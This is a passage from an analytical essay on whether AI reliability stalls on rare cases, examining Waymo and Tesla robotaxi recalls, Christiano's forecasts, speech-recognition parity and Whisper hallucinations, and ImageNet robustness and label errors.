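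The school district in Austin documented 19 violations, including one in which a student was still crossing the road. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its recent software changes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it was complete. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The first fix evidently did not solve the problem, though later software may have.

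The American Bazaar (2026) reports that Waymo also found at least 13 cases in which its cars had driven into freeway sections closed for construction, six in Phoenix in April 2026 and seven in San Francisco in May. According to NHTSA, as quoted in the Miami Herald, the software either did not recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. For example, a car might correctly avoid a truck but enter the construction zone as a result.

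Waymo stopped driving on freeways in May 2026 and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. It began updating the software on June 16 and returned to freeways on June 25, according to the recall entry *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones*. *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese news report on Waymo's filings, counts eight more cases of the problem between October 1 and November 6. Waymo then restricted where the cars could go, but three more drove into closed lanes on November 9. None of the eleven cases caused a collision or injury.

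California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard" to public safety. The ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo also suspended freeway driving in other states. It filed a new recall on November 19, covering 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy then.

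On the same day, Waymo filed another recall, over a stranger accident. In May 2026, one of its cars stopped at a junction after recognising a police officer's hand signal. Other vehicles then passed between them, blocking the car's view of the officer. Once they had passed, the car drove into the junction without a signal to go and hit another vehicle. Waymo said the software had not retained the instruction to stop while the officer was out of sight. A human driver would rarely make this mistake.

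In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. Waymo updated its maps and tightened its weather limits by April 20, 2026, but CBS News reports that it had to pause service in Georgia and Texas in May because cars were entering flooded streets.

These failures partly support premise 2. They occurred in unusual situations and kept Waymo's cars off some roads years after the cars had become safer than people on ordinary streets. But under the long-tail model, a system handles a situation correctly once it has encountered it. Waymo's engineers knew about school buses and closed lanes and had changed the software for both, yet the cars failed again. A closed lane may be many rare situations rather than one, because it can look different every night, with cones in one place and a patrol car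 in another. Alternatively, the engineers may have fixed the wrong thing. The recalls do not show which explanation is right.

Several of the quick fixes, though sensible for a taxi company, also improved reliability by narrowing the task. Waymo withdrew from freeways, avoided roads that tend to flood and stopped driving in some kinds of weather.

The crash statistics leave out nearly all of these errors. A car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child does not add to the injury count, and the human benchmark excludes freeways. People also drive past stopped school buses, and the injury data cannot show whether Waymo's cars did so more or less often than people do.

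### Tesla's driverless service

Tesla is the other large American company trying to run driverless taxis. By November 2026 its service covered five cities in Texas and three in Florida, according to IBTimes Australia's *10 Things You Must Know About Tesla's Cybercab*. Tesla still used a safety supervisor in the San Francisco Bay Area. It had about 1,307 taxis registered in Texas, most of them modified from its ordinary Model Y.

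On September 3, 2026, Tesla also began carrying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seat car without a steering wheel or pedals. It started with more than 40 of them, according to Centrum.cz's *Tesla Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály a přesto už jezdí po ulicích*. The next day, NHTSA announced that it would examine how Tesla had certified the car, since federal safety standards were written for cars with steering wheels.

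Tesla's coverage in late 2026 thus looks broadly similar to Waymo's, but nobody can compare their safety in the same way. Companies must report crashes but not the distance they drive, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteered its driverless mileage. IBTimes Australia reports about 573 Cybercabs in Austin and no major incidents in their first two months or so. Even if all 573 had been there from the start and driven 100 miles a day each for ten weeks, they would have covered about four million miles. Human drivers in Waymo's cities would have about one serious crash over that distance. A clean record so far would therefore be unsurprising for a car roughly as safe as a human driver, or even for one that is somewhat less safe.

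### How long driving stalled

Measuring the stall from the 2014 ride favors premise 1, because that ride did not show human parity. Even from that starting point, the length of the stall depends on what counts as its end.

| End point | Date | Years since 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| First California permit for tests with nobody behind the wheel | 2018 | 4 |
| Driverless service open to the public in one city | 2020 | 6 |
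| End of the period in which IIHS found fewer crashes than among people | 2024 | 10 |
| Driving without human help on any road and in any weather | Not yet reached in November 2026 | More than 12 |

The last row comes closest to the unfiltered task. On that measure, autonomous driving has stalled for over a decade, which is the strongest version of the case for premise 2. The 2024 date for human-level safety on city streets is probably too late, because the IIHS data start in 2021 and the cars may already have been safer than people then.

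Rare cases probably explain only part of the delay. The pandemic hurt the whole taxi business, permits took time, and Karpathy attributed the small number of Waymo cars in 2025 to cost. Waymo's weekly rides grew twenty-five-fold between 2023 and 2025, although its advantage over human drivers in injury crashes was already large. Building cars and opening depots takes years even when the software is good enough. Rare cases did directly cause one delay, the freeway ban.

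Little of the record shows self-driving cars that were about as safe as people. Until about 2020, nearly all self-driving cars had a safety driver. In the data from 2021 onwards, driverless Waymo cars already crash about a third as often as people do. Excluding Austin, where Waymo had driven too little for a fair comparison, San Francisco comes closest to parity with its 35% reduction, and reporting may account for much of that.

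The public data begin after the cars have passed the human level because a company that cares about its reputation keeps the safety driver until the car is clearly good enough. The cars may have spent several years near the human level without anybody outside the company seeing it, but there is no evidence from driving that they did. They also became better at some things than at others. By 2026 they had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than people did, but they still drove into closed lanes that most people would have avoided. This resembles the mixture of superhuman and subhuman skills that MIRI expects from AI in general.

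### Christiano's bets

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a public forecast about self-driving and later explained what he had learned from getting it wrong. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that people would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten American cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen such bets because nearly everyone he asked disagreed with him. He put the chance at 60% in April 2016 and below 50% by 2018.

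He lost. In July 2023 he thought only Phoenix might meet the standard, and that San Francisco was close. One reader named eight cities where Cruise was operating or seemed about to start, but others objected that its San Francisco service hardly counted, because it had a waiting list and ran only at night in half the city. Cruise later lost its California permits, so the sceptics were right not to rely on its announcements.

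Christiano thought in hindsight that 30% to 40% would have been a reasonable estimate in 2016, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. He also disputed the common story that everyone had been wildly optimistic. Investors had funded the technology and Elon Musk had made bold predictions, but the people Christiano spoke to in the industry mostly thought even 50% was too high.

When readers asked for a new forecast, he gave a median of two and a half years, or about January 2026, for ten of the fifty largest American cities to have a self-driving service that anyone could use. Waymo was in five cities in late 2025 and in more than ten by November 2026, so his second forecast was off by less than a year, assuming enough of those cities are among the fifty largest. His original bet was off by about three years.

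Some people conclude from self-driving that the difficulty of achieving reliability will hold AI back nearly everywhere. Christiano thought this relied too much on one example, since driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance, even for people. Waymo's cars have since surpassed human reliability on city streets. This weakens the claim that machines cannot match human reliability on open roads, but it does much less to weaken the claim that reliability takes a long time. Christiano also concluded from self-driving that the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" is much wider than it looks from outside, and he expected the same throughout machine learning.

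His forecasts for AI in general moved only slightly. In July 2023 he gave about a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would have as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. That was close to the chance he would, in hindsight, have given self-driving taxis over their seven-year period. He considered the AI forecast better informed, because he had spent thousands of hours on advanced AI and only 10 to 20 on self-driving cars. People who worked on self-driving had told him that his estimate was too high, while the AI researchers he most respected thought that 30% by 2033 was too low.

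## Speech recognition

Speech recognition is a better test of premise 1 than driving, because researchers have given people and programs the same recordings and counted the mistakes each made. People usually say, mostly correctly, that programs caught up with humans in about 2016, then failed for years at accents, noise and several people talking at once. The date depends on which humans the programs are compared with.

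### Counting wrong words

The standard measure is the *word error rate*. Somebody makes a careful transcript of a recording, called the reference. Researchers then find the smallest number of changes that turns the reference into the program's output. They count the words that the program replaced (S), left out (D) and added (I), and divide by the number of words in the reference (N):

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

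Suppose somebody says "put the kettle on before the guests arrive" and the program writes "put the cattle on before guests arrive early". The program has replaced "kettle", left out the second "the" and added "early". It made three errors on eight spoken words, so its error rate is 37.5%. The rate can exceed 100% if the program adds enough words.

Word error rate counts every word equally, so dropping "not" from a twenty-word instruction about a medicine gives the same 5% error rate as dropping "please". Researchers also have to decide whether to remove stutters and words like "um" before scoring. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, found that this choice can change which of two commercial programs scores better on the same recordings.

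### The Switchboard dispute

Programs first matched people on speech read aloud. In 2015, Deep Speech 2 had an error rate of 5.33% on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Human transcribers recruited online had a rate of 5.83%, according to *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025).

Conversation is harder to transcribe because people hesitate and correct themselves. The best-known test was Switchboard, a set of telephone calls in which strangers discuss an assigned topic. The error rates of leading programs fell from 19.3% in 2000 to 8.0% in 2015, according to *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015). Researchers often put the human error rate at 4%, but nobody could say where that number came from.

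Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, measured the human error rate for Microsoft. The company already sent recordings to a transcription firm every week, and one week the researchers included the test calls without saying so. One transcriber wrote down each call and another corrected the transcript. Their error rate was 5.9%, compared with 5.8% for Microsoft's program. The program was also slightly ahead on CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft announced that it had reached human parity.

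IBM repeated the measurement with more careful transcribers. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) used three transcribers whose past work had been good. The transcribers listened to the recordings three or four times and spent 12 to 14 hours on each hour of audio. A senior colleague then checked their transcripts. The table gives the word error rates from both papers.

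| Transcriber | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's professionals, doing routine work | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's three professionals, before the check | 5.3% to 6.1% | 6.9% to 8.7% |
| IBM's three professionals, after the check | 5.1% to 5.6% | 6.8% to 7.8% |
| Microsoft's program | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's program | 5.5% | 10.3% |

IBM compared its program with the best of three transcribers whose work had been checked, who had an error rate of 5.1%, and concluded that nobody had reached parity. If it had chosen the weakest of the three, at 5.6%, its program would have had the lower error rate. *Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (2021) also points out that IBM's transcribers knew they were in an experiment. Microsoft's comparison is more suitable for dating parity with a typical human, since professionals on an ordinary day are probably at least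 as good as an ordinary person. By that standard, programs reached parity on Switchboard in 2016.

The dispute on Switchboard was over a difference of less than a tenth of a nine. Even IBM's careful transcribers had only about 1.3 nines per word, or about 95% of words correct, and most of their errors were trivial, such as writing "was" for "is". Human drivers have far more nines per mile, so a program needs much less reliability to match a human transcriber than to match a human driver.

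On CallHome the programs were clearly behind IBM's transcribers. Saon and colleagues attributed Microsoft's much higher human error rate there to words that its transcribers had left out. They said programs did so well on Switchboard partly because 36 of the 40 speakers in the test also appeared in the training data, some in as many as eight conversations, so the programs had already learned their voices. Nearly all the training calls were also between strangers, which helped with Switchboard but not with the family conversations on CallHome.

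### What the telephone test left out

Switchboard callers spoke directly into a telephone, and the programs received each side of the call separately. The programs therefore didn't have to transcribe people far from a microphone or several people talking over each other.

The test also covered a limited range of accents. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested commercial programs from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They used 2,141 short recordings from each group, matched by length and by the speaker's age and gender. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's program had the lowest error rates, at 27% and 15%. If a transcript with an error rate above 50% is useless, 23% of the transcripts for Black speakers were useless,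 compared with 1.6% for white speakers.

These rates are far above the 5.8% Microsoft had reported on Switchboard, although its commercial program may have been weaker than its research one. The study used expert transcripts as its reference, so it does not show how many errors an ordinary listener would have made.

The gap apparently arose because the programs had trouble with pronunciation, not with unusual words. About 98% to 99% of the words that Black and white speakers each used were in the programs' vocabularies, and the gap was just as large when the two groups said identical phrases. In Rochester, New York, where the Black speakers used relatively few features of African American Vernacular English, the median error rate for them was 20%, close to the rates for white speakers.

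This complicates premise 2. African American English is common in the United States, but it was probably rare in the recordings the programs learned from. This kind of difference between training data and the data a system processes in use is called *distribution shift*. A company that knows which voices are missing can record them.

Names are closer to a true long tail, because there are many of them and most come up rarely. *Decoding disparities*, a study of conversations between nurses and patients at home, found that Amazon's general program got 61% of medical names wrong and its medical version got 46% wrong.

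Overlapping voices and loud noise still caused severe failures in 2025. In *Moravec's Paradox* (2025), an AI system's transcripts of overlapping speech were largely unintelligible, and its error rate in heavy noise was above 80%. In a test with voices coming from different places, human listeners correctly repeated a chosen speaker's sentence 92% of the time. Only nine volunteers took part, and some of the human figures for noisy speech came from earlier studies. The AI system also did much better on overlapping speech when other software separated the voices first.

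### Training on varied audio

In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition program trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet. A typical academic collection had about 1,000 hours. Whisper's training data also covered many more kinds of speaker, room, microphone and language.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, explained why this variety mattered. By then the best program had an error rate of 1.4% on LibriSpeech, compared with 5.8% for people. But developers had trained such programs on other recordings from the same collection, whereas the human transcribers had not practiced on it. On other collections, programs that had matched or beaten a person on LibriSpeech made about twice as many errors as the person did.

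Radford and colleagues tested Whisper on datasets it had not been trained on and reported that its accuracy and robustness came close to human levels. A single change in the training data improved its performance on many accents and noisy rooms at once.

### Invented sentences

Whisper also introduced a new kind of rare failure. It produces a transcript piece by piece, predicting what comes next from both the sound and the text so far. When the sound is unclear or absent, it can produce a fluent sentence that nobody spoke, which researchers call *hallucination*. OpenAI noticed a mild form of this during development. Many transcripts on the internet include the speaker's name, so early versions guessed names and were almost always wrong. OpenAI fixed this by briefly training Whisper further on transcripts without names.

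In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) found more serious cases. In April and May 2023 they ran 13,140 short clips from recorded interviews through Whisper. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Whisper invented text for 1.4% of the clips. In one, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper transcribed this roughly, then added: "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." On a second run, it produced a different recipe.

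The researchers judged 38% of the invented passages harmful, for example because they described violence or said somebody had an illness. Whisper invented text for 1.2% of other speakers' recordings and 1.7% of those from people with aphasia, whose speech probably led to more errors because it contains longer pauses. The true rates may be higher, because the researchers found invented text by comparing two runs and so missed any that was the same in both.

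Invented sentences barely raise the word error rate. If 1.4% of transcripts contain an invented sentence as long as the real speech, the average rises by only 1.4 percentage points. A doctor reading a patient's notes would care much more about those sentences than about a hundred missing "and"s.

Whisper improved quickly. In December 2023, the researchers retested the 187 pieces that had produced inventions, and only 12 still did. Chance explains little of this drop, because 125 of the 187 had produced inventions in both earlier runs. But the researchers also found one new invention in a random sample of 250 pieces, which is compatible with an overall rate after the update of anywhere from about 0.01% to 2%.

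Programs from five other companies invented nothing on the same 187 pieces, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had picked those pieces because Whisper failed on them, so the result was weak evidence about the other programs. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), three newer programs, including Qwen3-ASR, invented text for 25% to 29% of recordings that contained only noise.

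Whisper does worse still on some recordings without speech, even though OpenAI included such recordings in its training. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Barański and colleagues in which a later version, Whisper large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech. Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured a rate of 86.9% on another set of sounds and cut it to 27.3%, an improvement of half a nine, by adjusting the network's internal activity (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, 2026). *Calm-Whisper* (2025) reports a cut of more than 80% with a different method. These methods help only people who use them, and *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) warns that the fault can spread to programs that developers train on Whisper's transcripts.

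### Error rates in 2025 and 2026

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a continuing comparison of speech recognition programs, which covered 86 programs in March 2026. The best had an average error rate of 5.42% on short English clips from audiobooks, podcasts, meetings, company earnings calls and other sources. The best result on long recordings was 7.32%. Whisper large-v3 had error rates of 7.44% on short clips and 11.2% on long recordings.

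These recordings are far more varied than Switchboard, so comparing the 5.42% rate with Microsoft's 5.8% may understate the progress. The long recordings include the collection of interviews with Black Americans that Koenecke and colleagues used in 2020, but an average over several collections cannot show whether the gap between Black and white speakers has closed. Mei and colleagues still found more errors for African American speakers than for white ones in transcripts they collected from six commercial programs in October 2023.

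The leaderboard does not include human transcribers, but *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) compared programs with 20 listeners. The listeners transcribed recordings of people reading sentences aloud, with background noise up to nearly twice as powerful as the voice, and could pause and replay them. Their error rate was 14.4%, compared with 5.0% for the best program, Parakeet. Whisper Base, a small version from 2022, roughly matched the listeners at 14.6%. In quiet recordings, the listeners' error rate was 4.9%, while Parakeet and the Whisper versions ranged from 1.9% to 3.0%. Heavier noise or a weaker program may explain why *Moravec's Paradox* found such poor results a year earlier.

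These averages don't show how badly Whisper can fail. It sometimes repeats a phrase over and over, and in one case it made more than 21 errors for every word in the recording. De Oliveira and colleagues capped each recording's error rate at 100% to keep such cases from dominating the averages.

People still did better on some other material. In *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026), the program's transcripts of American religious radio differed from a human's by 5.14% of words. Two humans' transcripts differed by 2.57%, though part of that agreement may come from shared transcription habits. In *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025), people copied licence plates from damaged radio recordings more accurately than Google's program did, but a program based on Whisper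 beat them in some of the milder conditions.

Medical conversations can be much harder to transcribe. In the home-nursing study, Amazon's general program was the most accurate, with a median error rate of 39%, compared with 84% for Whisper. When somebody spoke fewer than five words, the error rate for Amazon's program was 86%, mainly because it often assigned the words to the wrong person. Misattribution is a serious fault in a medical record, where it matters whether the nurse or the patient said "twice a day".

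Mei and colleagues found error rates of 12% to 17% among speakers with the language disorder aphasia, depending on the program, and 6% to 9% among other speakers. The average was about 30% for speakers with the most severe type of aphasia. None of these studies measured errors in court transcripts, although Koenecke and colleagues warned that an invented sentence in one could affect a judgment.

Speech recognition that only matched a typical listener would be of little use to some speakers. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes a program for one Czech speaker whom untrained listeners could not understand at all from audio alone. The best of four personal assistants still understood the speaker significantly better than the program.

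### Whether the stall has ended

The stall is over for recordings of a single person reading aloud. Programs matched people on audiobooks in 2015, and the result for Whisper Base suggests that they had also done so in moderate background noise by 2022. For ordinary recordings in which one person speaks at a time, 2022 is a reasonable but less certain date for the end of the stall, about six years after programs reached parity on Switchboard. The radio result suggests that careful human transcribers may still do better than programs on some of these recordings.

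Programs had not caught up with people on overlapping voices in 2025, and in 2026 they still wrote sentences for recordings without speech, a mistake that people hardly ever make. The unfiltered task includes all these conditions, so the stall on it has lasted at least ten years and continues.

Rare cases account for only part of that time. Accents and noisy rooms are common, and programs handled them badly largely because developers had trained them on narrow collections of speech. Invented sentences fit premise 2 better, since they are rare in ordinary recordings and have persisted despite several attempts to remove them. But they became a problem after 2016, with the kind of program that solved many of the older problems, so a count of the failures known in 2016 would have missed them.

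## Robust image recognition

Between 2012 and 2015, programs matched people on the standard test of naming what is in a photograph. They then did much worse on newly collected photographs, distorted pictures, and pictures altered to fool them. People who argue from rare errors mean these later failures when they cite image recognition.

### Parity on ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million photographs in more than 20,000 categories, according to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). A yearly contest that began in 2010 used 1,000 categories, from dog breeds to picket fences. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014) describes the 2014 contest, in which teams had about 1.2 million photographs for training and 100,000 for testing. A program made five guesses for each photograph. Its *top-5 error* was the share of photographs for which none of the five matched the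 official label. *Top-1 error* counts only the first guess.

The human error rate that people usually quote, 5.1%, comes from one of two annotators tested in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). That annotator practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 others. The second annotator practised on only 100, labelled 258 and had an error rate of 12.0%. Untrained people do worse, mostly because they don't know which categories exist. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five untrained people tried the test on a web page that Karpathy had built. Their median error rate was 19%, and the lowest was 11%.

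| Person or program | Year | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Contest winner | 2010 | 28.2% |
| Median of five untrained people | 2020 | 19% |
| Contest winner | 2012 | 16.4% |
| Annotator with little practice | 2014 | 12.0% |
| Contest winner | 2014 | 6.7% |
| Annotator with more practice | 2014 | 5.1% |
| First program reported to beat that annotator | 2015 | 4.94% |
| Contest winner | 2015 | 3.57% |
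| Contest winner | 2017 | 2.25% |

The 2012 winner also had a version trained on extra data, which reached 15.3%. By either figure, programs passed the typical untrained person in 2012 and the better annotator in 2015. This fits Harms's claim that image recognition programs were far better than people by around 2017.

The 2015 claim rested on a comparison with one annotator, tested on only 1,500 photographs. The annotator's true error rate could have been anywhere from about 4.0% to 6.2%, so a program with an error rate of 4.94% had not clearly beaten even that one person. The program that won later that year, with an error rate of 3.57%, clearly had. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), which reported the 4.94% result, warned that it did not mean machines were better than people at recognising objects in general.

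The annotator's mistakes support that warning. About 37% were failures to tell similar animals apart, in a test with more than 120 breeds of dog, and another 24% came from not knowing that the right category was on the list. Failure to recognise a small or thin object, such as a quill in somebody's hand, accounted for about 21% of the mistakes made by GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, but none of the annotator's.

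Top-5 error also hides some mistakes. The test has five categories of turtle, so a program that can't tell turtles apart can guess all five and be right every time. Top-1 error, on the other hand, counts some reasonable answers as mistakes. One photograph shows people in wedding clothes in front of a fence, and its official label is "picket fence", so a program that answers "gown" is marked wrong.

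In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues fixed both problems by allowing one guess and accepting any label that fits the photograph. Five of the researchers trained for the test, wrote a guide to the categories and consulted a dog show judge. They spent a median of 26 seconds on each photograph and got between 91.9% and 97.3% right. The best program of early 2020, which had learned from a billion Instagram pictures, got 95.5%. By this more careful measure, programs reached the level of trained people around 2020, five years after the first claim.

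Even then, the programs' knowledge of animals made up for weaker performance on everyday objects. On the 590 categories of objects, the weakest of the five people got 97.0% right and the best program got 95.0%. This weakens premise 1 for image recognition, because AI matched people early on a test where much of the difficulty was knowing dog breeds and the list of categories. Recognising a cup or a nail is closer to an ordinary case, and the best program was still worse at that than trained people in 2020.

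### New photographs from the same source

*Robustness* is how well a program keeps its accuracy when pictures differ from the ones it learned from. The mildest test uses new photographs that differ as little as possible from the originals. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) rebuilt ImageNet's test from scratch. The researchers took photographs from the same website, Flickr, uploaded around the same time as the originals. They hired workers through the same online service, gave them the original instructions, and chose 10,000 photographs whose labels the workers had confirmed.

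Every program did worse on the new test, called ImageNetV2, and most lost 11 to 14 percentage points of top-1 accuracy. The best program's top-1 accuracy fell from 83% to 72%. Its top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, a loss equal to about five years of progress in the contest. The new test had 10,000 photographs, so chance could explain a difference of only about one point.

One might suspect that researchers had spent years adjusting their programs to the old test photographs. In that case the newest programs should have lost the most, since they came after the most adjusting. They actually lost slightly less than older ones, and the ranking of the programs hardly changed. The results lay close to a straight line:

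new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

If the line continued, a program with a perfect score on the old photographs would get about 91% on the new ones. This is an extrapolation, because no program in the study came close to a perfect score.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder. When they built a test from only the easiest of their new photographs, the programs recovered almost exactly their old scores. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) instead attributes a substantial part of the loss to the larger share of new photographs that show several things with a valid label. Shankar and colleagues removed that problem by accepting any valid label, and the programs still lost 5 to 8 points. Multiple labels may therefore explain about half of the original loss.

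The same study is the best evidence that the rest of the loss was a real weakness. Its five human labellers had practised only on old photographs, yet their accuracy on the new ones changed by less than one percentage point. All five labelled the new photographs more accurately than the best program, which got 89.6% right. Three had seen the test photographs months earlier while checking labels, but the two who had not still scored 94.8% and 96.5%.

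Programs had therefore not matched people on new photographs by January 2020, five years after the first claim of parity. They have improved since. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reports that the best programs got more than 97% of ImageNet's photographs right when any valid label counted, about as many as the best of the five people. But that figure is for the original photographs, so it does not show whether programs have caught up on new ones.

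The new photographs came from the same website and showed the same thousand kinds of things in ordinary scenes. Programs still lost accuracy because of a small distribution shift that people barely noticed. These failures therefore don't fit the usual explanation that programs fail on rare cases.

### Distorted and unusual pictures

Harder tests use pictures that look obviously different. ImageNet-C, from 2019, adds noise, blur, artificial weather or digital damage to ImageNet photographs. ObjectNet, from the same year, shows household objects in unusual positions and places. ImageNet-A contains clear photographs of single objects, chosen because a widely used program, ResNet-50, got them wrong, so it shows that such failures exist but not how common they are.

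For several years, people did far better than programs on distorted pictures. Programs trained on huge collections of web pictures later closed much of the gap. The best-known early example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures paired with text and released in 2021.

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) suggested that CLIP and its successors may have done well on the old distortions because their training data already included them. The web is full of blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures, and the team easily found examples resembling ImageNet-C in LAION, a public collection of web pictures that many developers use for training.

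Li and colleagues invented six distortions that rarely appear on the web. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs, one covers it with stickers, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. Each comes in five strengths. Nineteen people with normal eyesight looked at distorted pictures for two and a half seconds each and then chose among 16 broad categories, such as "dog" or "chair". The researchers tested 58 programs on the same distortions.

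The best program did much better than the best person on stickers, overlapping shapes and a chequerboard of light and dark squares. The two were about equal on the other three distortions, though people beat every program on the strongest version of the vertical lines. Li and colleagues concluded that the best programs now match or outperform the best people on unfamiliar distortions.

The comparison somewhat favours programs. It uses the best program for each of the six distortions, rather than one program for all six. People also had only a few seconds, and might have done better with the 26 seconds per photograph that Shankar and colleagues' labellers took. But a driver often has less time than that, so a quick glance is the right comparison for some uses.

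Many individual programs remain fragile. Choosing from only the 16 categories, one large network correctly named 99.8% of undistorted photographs, but only 51% of those broken into vertical lines and 25% of those with stickers. After further training on distorted photographs, it got 94% and 67%. The vertical-line result improved by almost a whole nine after a single round of training. As with accents in speech recognition, developers can remove much of a weakness like this once they know about it and have suitable examples.

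With some exceptions, the best programs had roughly matched people on digital distortions by June 2025, ten years after programs matched the trained annotator. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) compared current kinds of program with people on distorted pictures that Geirhos and colleagues published in 2021. The programs were usually more accurate on clear or nearly clear pictures, but people often did better when the blur was strong. Neither study tested objects in odd positions, so they don't show whether programs have caught up with people on pictures like ObjectNet's.

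### Different mistakes

Programs can be as accurate as people and still fail on different pictures. Researchers measure this with *error consistency*, written κ. They count how often two observers agree, meaning that both are right or both are wrong about a picture, and compare this with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means that the two observers fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means that their failures overlap no more than chance would produce. In Russakovsky and colleagues' figures from 2014, the better annotator and GoogLeNet agreed on 92.1% of the 1,500 photographs. Given their error rates, they would have agreed on 88.8% by chance, so κ was about 0.3.

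In 2025, Li and colleagues found values from 0 to 0.4 between people and programs, the same range Geirhos and colleagues had found earlier, although programs had become far more accurate. Xu and colleagues report that no kind of program agrees with people nearly as much as people agree with each other. They found that *vision-language models*, which learn from pictures and text together, are the most consistently similar to people.

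In 2014 the human annotator and GoogLeNet were both wrong on only 2% of photographs, so a person and a program can catch many mistakes by checking each other's answers. But people find it hard to predict where the program will fail, because the pictures that confuse it may look easy to them.

### Pictures altered to cause mistakes

An attacker can search for a small change to a picture that makes a program give a wrong answer. Researchers call the altered picture an *adversarial example*. The change can be too small for a person to notice.

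A program is robust to such changes on a given picture if it gives the right answer for every version of the picture within some small distance of the original. This test measures worst-case performance, and programs trained in the ordinary way do very badly on it even when they name almost all unaltered photographs correctly.

The long-tail model does not describe these failures well. A carefully chosen pattern of tiny changes almost never occurs by chance, so collecting more photographs adds few examples of it to the training data. Developers can generate altered pictures for training, but an attacker can then look for a different change.

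This kind of robustness is also largely separate from the other two. Shankar and colleagues noted in 2020 that nobody had shown that methods for resisting adversarial examples restore the accuracy lost on new photographs.

Shankar and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures in ways that fooled both programs and people who had little time to look. Comparing the two fairly is difficult because an attacker can study a program's inner workings, or try thousands of changes and see how it responds, but cannot do this to a person. There is no good evidence that programs have matched people on altered pictures, so this part of the stall has no end date.

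That matters more for a program that blocks banned pictures on a website than for one that sorts family photographs, because some people want to get past the block. Stalled progress on adversarial examples supports premise 2 only if the "unfiltered task" includes opponents who look for mistakes.

### Wrong labels can look like a stall

A program can also appear stuck because some of the test's labels are wrong. If 6% of them are false, a program that names every picture correctly will still get a top-1 error of about 6%, so it will seem to have only 1.2 nines. It can raise its score only by learning to repeat the labellers' mistakes.

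Six percent is a realistic share of wrong labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, estimated that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong. The validation set contains 50,000 labelled photographs that researchers commonly use for testing. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, reports 11.1% from one complete relabelling and 15.7% from another. The two relabellings disagree about whether the original label is right for 14% of the photographs, so there is no exact figure. With 11.1% of labels wrong, a perfect program would appear to have less than one nine.

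By 2020, programs had become good enough for flaws in ImageNet's labels to matter. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, collected new labels from people and found that some programs predicted these better than the original labels did. They also found that recent programs had improved much less on the new labels than on the old ones. Some of the apparent progress had therefore come from learning the habits of ImageNet's labellers.

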